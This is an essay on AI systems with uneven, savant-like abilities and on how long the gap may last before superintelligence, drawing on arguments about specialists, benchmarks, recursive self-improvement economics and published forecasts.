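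The savant-like stage can also end well before superintelligence arrives. It ends once the system's weakest ability reaches roughly the level of an ordinary adult, when the system may still be far from superhuman at many things. People who disagree about the order of events therefore mostly disagree about how long that gap lasts and what kinds of system exist during it.

### Why calculation and recall came early

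Calculation had the advantage that computers can easily check the answers. Knight Lee (2024) points out in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that nobody can check a long-term strategy this way, because it takes years to see whether it worked. He therefore expects early AGI to be better at engineering than at strategy.

Seth Herd, replying to the post, objects that people learn strategy mainly from other people's successes and failures, which an AI can also read about. Knight Lee answers that the stories people pass on are a biased sample, because people prefer stories that are surprising or confirm their beliefs. Neither offers measurements. The bias Lee describes would also mislead human readers, so it doesn't explain why AI should end up worse at strategy than they are.

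Recall also had the advantage of plentiful data. Thousands of documents state the boiling point of water, and training a model to predict their text rewards it for storing that fact. Other knowledge is seldom written down. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter attributes this to the models learning from written judgments, which leave out some of the judges' real reasons.

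The human standard for calculation is also unusually low. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines easily do many things that people find hard, such as chess, but struggle with things that people do effortlessly, such as walking. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution, which shaped us for the tasks our ancestors needed to survive. Few people can reliably add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads, although the brain has tens of billions of neurons. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a good program. A machine can therefore become superhuman at these tasks without being very sophisticated.

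Moravec's observation suggests that everyday causal understanding may be hard for machines because it comes easily to people, while formal causal inference may be easy for machines because it is hard for people and follows explicit rules. Even infants, for example, expect objects to persist. But a task that is hard for machines may not stay hard for long, as the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 showed.

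A system that gains a superhuman skill will probably keep it. Schneider finds it difficult to see why designers would "tamp down" such a skill merely to fit the definition of strict AGI. Developers do train models to refuse some dangerous requests, but this limits when a model uses a skill and doesn't reduce the skill itself to the human level.

### Whether human-level AI has to come first

In what Schneider calls the "Standard View", developers first build an AGI with roughly the abilities of a normal person. That AGI then designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, and superintelligence follows rapidly. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

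Schneider accepts that humanity may have only one chance to control a superintelligence, but she denies that strict AGI must come before it. Today's chatbots already read and write far faster than anyone can. If developers fixed all the chatbots' deficits and left these skills alone, the resulting system would exceed people in some ways and at least equal them in the rest, without ever having had a normal person's profile of abilities. She warns that people who wait for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is near could miss the systems that lead to it.

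Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and compare the process to climbing a mountain. Every climber who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, but climbers can take different paths. So even if intelligence could be measured on one scale, a system could reach an overall human level with a mixture of abilities very unlike a human's. They also doubt that such a scale exists, in which case the summit and the three-quarter mark are not well defined.

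These arguments count against strict AGI, but many people use "AGI" for a system that is *at least* as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition and still be far better than people at calculation. If abilities improve gradually, any route to superintelligence must include such a stage, because a system has to match people at nearly everything before it can greatly exceed them.

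The more important disagreement is about when self-improvement can begin. A system needs to be good at AI research to design a better AI, but that does not obviously require understanding a joke or knowing how to comfort a child. A savant-like system could therefore start improving itself, which requires human-level AI on the standard view. Whether it would overcome its own weaknesses depends on how much AI research can reduce them.

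### Whether the unevenness could be permanent

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think hyperintelligence is much more likely than a superintelligence that can outperform us at virtually all intellectual tasks. They evidently mean that AI will keep some significant weaknesses, since the claim is trivial if "hyperintelligence" includes superintelligence, as it does in Schneider's use of the term. They reason that as long as AI is built differently from us, we will probably still do better at some things.

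A different design is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but it doesn't show that any particular ability will stay below ours. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people can't beat it at any kind of long multiplication. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also requires an obstacle that would hold back certain abilities as others improve.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that limited resources are that obstacle. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. For example, suppose a learner sees a series of yes-or-no labels and has to predict the next one. Across all possible series, half continue with "yes" and half with "no", so every method is right half the time. A method can do better only by relying on an assumption about the problems it will meet, and it will do worse when the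 assumption is false.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same weights. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each piece of text to specialised parts of the network. They conclude that a system built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry will probably do each task worse than a specialist would.

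All of this could be true without preventing superintelligence. The theorem averages over every possible problem, and most of those have no pattern, whereas the problems people care about share a lot of structure. A general system can also lose to every specialist and still be superhuman, for example if a person scores 100 on a task, the general system 300 and a specialist 400. Competition for weights could still keep an ability below the human level in a small network, but developers can build larger ones.

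Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that human brains are general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Who is right doesn't affect the timing of superintelligence, because the usual definition compares AI with people rather than an ideal learner.

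Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for an AI that can *adapt* to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Such an AI might be worse than an ordinary adult at an unfamiliar task in the morning and better by the afternoon. A single test could record a deficit that an hour's practice would remove, so the profile should include scores from before and after practice.

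### Many specialists acting as one system

If specialists remain better than general systems, developers could combine them. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that evolution made us intelligent this way. He held that any program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes it stupid about others, so the brain contains many specialised programs, such as those for judging distances, reading facial expressions and avoiding infection. Adding programs lets the whole solve more problems, though never all of them.

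Tooby thought the hard part was making the specialists work together. The system has to identify which problems each specialist is good at, translate between their ways of storing information, and decide which should prevail when they conflict. As an example of such a conflict, he described getting stuck halfway up a cliff while climbing. His fear of falling made him want to stay still, but he had to move to reach safety.

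A simple calculation shows how much depends on the choice of specialist. If each specialist answers 99 per cent of questions correctly within its own field and 20 per cent outside it, and the system picks the right specialist 80 per cent of the time, its overall score is:

0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 20 = 83.2 per cent

People who score 90 per cent would outperform the system, even though for every field it has a specialist that can beat them. To overtake them, the system would have to pick the right specialist about 89 per cent of the time. Better coordination would not help if every component were weak at causal reasoning.

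Later evidence has weakened the strongest form of Tooby's law. Tooby wrote that intelligence would not simply appear once computers had enough transistors, but since then a single training method, applied to larger networks and more text, has produced models that translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. A defender of the law could reply that training has assembled many specialised parts inside these models. That may be true, but then developers do not need to design each part themselves, and the law is no longer an obstacle to building a general system.

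*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how a collection of this kind could become superintelligent without containing any superintelligent individual. K. Eric Drexler thinks of AI as a range of services, such as translating text, recognising images or designing a machine part. One important service is developing new services. A customer describes a need, and AI tools help interpret the request, build a system, test it and improve it after feedback. As more of these steps become automatic, the collection can acquire new abilities faster and faster. In the limit, it would cover every task people can do, and Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services".

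Because no single program in the collection has to rewrite itself, Drexler expects advanced services to come before AGI agents that pursue their own goals, and he doubts that such agents would add much value. He also distinguishes the ability to learn from competence, since a system that could learn anything would still lack every skill it had not yet had the time or data to learn.

In Drexler's account, each service may be narrower than a savant-like system, while the collection as a whole is a superintelligence. Testing the services separately would not reveal it. It makes sense to count the collection as one system if a user can give it any task and get a superhuman result without choosing the services or combining their answers. The market only partly fits Drexler's account, because the best-known AI products are built around broad models that perform many tasks themselves, although they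 also use tools and can divide work among copies.

Schneider considers systems that nobody designed as a whole. Companies have strong incentives to link their services, as when a phone unlocks a car and controls its music. She calls a company's linked services a "megasystem" and suggests that services from competing companies could also combine into one. Like an economy, such a system could behave in ways that the designers of its parts did not expect, and it might be hard to say where it begins and ends. Someone could therefore plausibly overlook a powerful system, but Schneider does not show that linking services corrects their deficits, and two chatbots with the same misconception may only reinforce it in each other.

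### Abilities that rise together

The case for a short gap between savant-like systems and superintelligence starts from the strong correlations between scores on AI benchmarks. If one underlying ability drives most of the others, AI abilities reach the human level at different times only because people are better at some tasks than others.

Suppose, in this case, that a model needs a capability score of 100 to beat people at calculation and 160 to beat them at building theories. If scores rise by 15 points a year, models will beat people at building theories (160 − 100) / 15 = 4 years after they beat them at calculation. Doubling the rate of progress would halve the gap. This estimate does not apply if the abilities have risen together only because developers worked on all of them.

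Some researchers, including Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, think AI has already reached the human level. According to an article by Erika Johnson, from their university, they look for both breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They do not require perfection, a body or humanlike thinking, since we still consider people intelligent when they lack some of these.

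Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers and say that leading models meet the standards of the lower two. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The middle tier includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

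Readers of Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog, raised several objections. One was that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any test of behaviour without being intelligent. That doesn't matter here, because savant-like systems and superintelligence are both defined by what they can do. Another reader said Chen and colleagues set the bar low by not expecting AI to match number theorists at number theory, even though AI has far more memory and data than any person. That would be a serious objection to calling the models superhuman, but it is weaker when they are compared with ordinary adults, few of whom know any number theory.

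One reader raised a more relevant objection, citing the economist Gary Smith, who asked several models to draw a possum and label a given number of body parts. They drew the animal well but labeled it worse than a child could, placing the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another reader replied that developers had probably added vision to the models as an afterthought and would fix the problem within one to three years. Both comments date from early 2026, and only a new test could show whether the fault remains.

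Even if Chen and colleagues are right, superintelligence may not be close. Chen warns against confusing superintelligence with general intelligence, and current models have not reached the highest tier of evidence. A broad system can also pass the lower tiers despite a few serious deficits. If tests showed that those deficits had gone, the savant-like stage would be over. A long period might follow in which AI was at least as good as ordinary adults at everything but far better than experts at only some things.

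### When AI does the research

The gap could also close quickly if AI became superhuman at AI research early and then worked on its own deficits. In the example with ten independent abilities, if AI research is the fourth to arrive and doubles the rate at which the other six follow, the average gap falls from 28 years to 16. If it multiplies the rate by ten, the average gap falls to about 6 years.

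Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strong this effect is. They model it as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable for the same amount of computation, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product:

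L = r × a × c

Here r is the return to research (how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster), a is the effect of AI's capabilities on research effort, and c is the effect of better algorithms on those capabilities. If L is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and amount of hardware, which Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration". If L is less than 1, progress slows unless developers keep adding people or hardware.

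They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that L reaches 1 if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual gain since the introduction of coding agents at about 9 per cent per point, so L is about 9/15, or 0.6. They also say that L has been rising and could pass 1 soon.

A loop that can't sustain itself may still have a large effect. If L stayed constant, the feedback would eventually multiply the growth rate due to other inputs by 1 / (1 − L). With L at 0.6, algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help. METR (2026) similarly criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

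The 9 per cent figure is a rough calculation based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which vary widely. Technical workers in one METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times. People may misjudge how much AI helps them. Survey answers can also be miscounted, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

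Anthropic also publishes direct measures of how much of its work AI does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an independent check would be valuable.

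A share of 26 per cent limits how much faster research could be, but it doesn't mean that research is 26 per cent faster. If that share represents 26 per cent of the time the work used to take, and the steps have to be done in sequence, research would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its part instantly. To double the speed this way, AI would have to take over at least half the work. Claude presumably also helps with the work that people lead, which would allow a larger speedup.

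Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar bottleneck within the algorithms themselves. Let two processes have efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and let their computing costs add up, so that the overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, A is 0.5. If AI makes the second process a hundred times more efficient but can't improve the first, A rises only to 0.99. The result is a "growth spurt" that stops once the first process takes up nearly all the effort.

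The most important distinction for savant-like systems is the one Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are needed to keep the loop going. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising code, and probably at other tasks that are easy to check, such as parts of mathematics, without improving as fast at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues expect such progress to be exceptionally jagged, but say it might eventually spread to harder tasks.

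Self-improvement could therefore make a system *more* savant-like. In the example with ten abilities, if automated research speeds up eight and leaves two untouched, those two still take an average of 15 years to arrive, however quickly the others do, so the gap could not fall below about 14 years.

Deficits in causal reasoning could fall on either side of this line. Automated research should help with causal problems that a computer can generate and grade. Theories about medicine or society have to fit real-world data, and faster computers do not shorten the time it takes to see whether patients recover. An AI researcher would also need to choose good questions and interpret results. In two recent trials, agents completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the agents' work.

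Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps for lack of energy or chips. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it sees no sign of the trend flattening. In the second, people remain in charge but become much more productive, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic places itself in the second, which fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the self-improvement loop is strong but not yet self-sustaining.

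### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported median forecasts for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

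The institute's definition requires AI to do better than 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so the date depends on the occupation that AI masters last. As in the waiting-time example, requiring every ability instead of most of them can add many years. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

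People at AI companies tend to expect faster change. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Company leaders know about unpublished results, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

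None of these forecasts is about the gap between savant-like systems and superintelligence. The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart, which roughly indicates how long its forecasters expect the step from limited to fuller generality to take. But two different groups of forecasters gave these dates, and neither question requires AI to greatly exceed people at nearly everything. It would be more useful to ask forecasters how many years will pass between the first AI that outperforms the best human researchers at improving algorithms and the first with no ability below the level of an ordinary adult. A negative answer would mean they expect the deficits to disappear before AI can take over the research. A large positive answer would mean they expect a long period of powerful savant-like systems.
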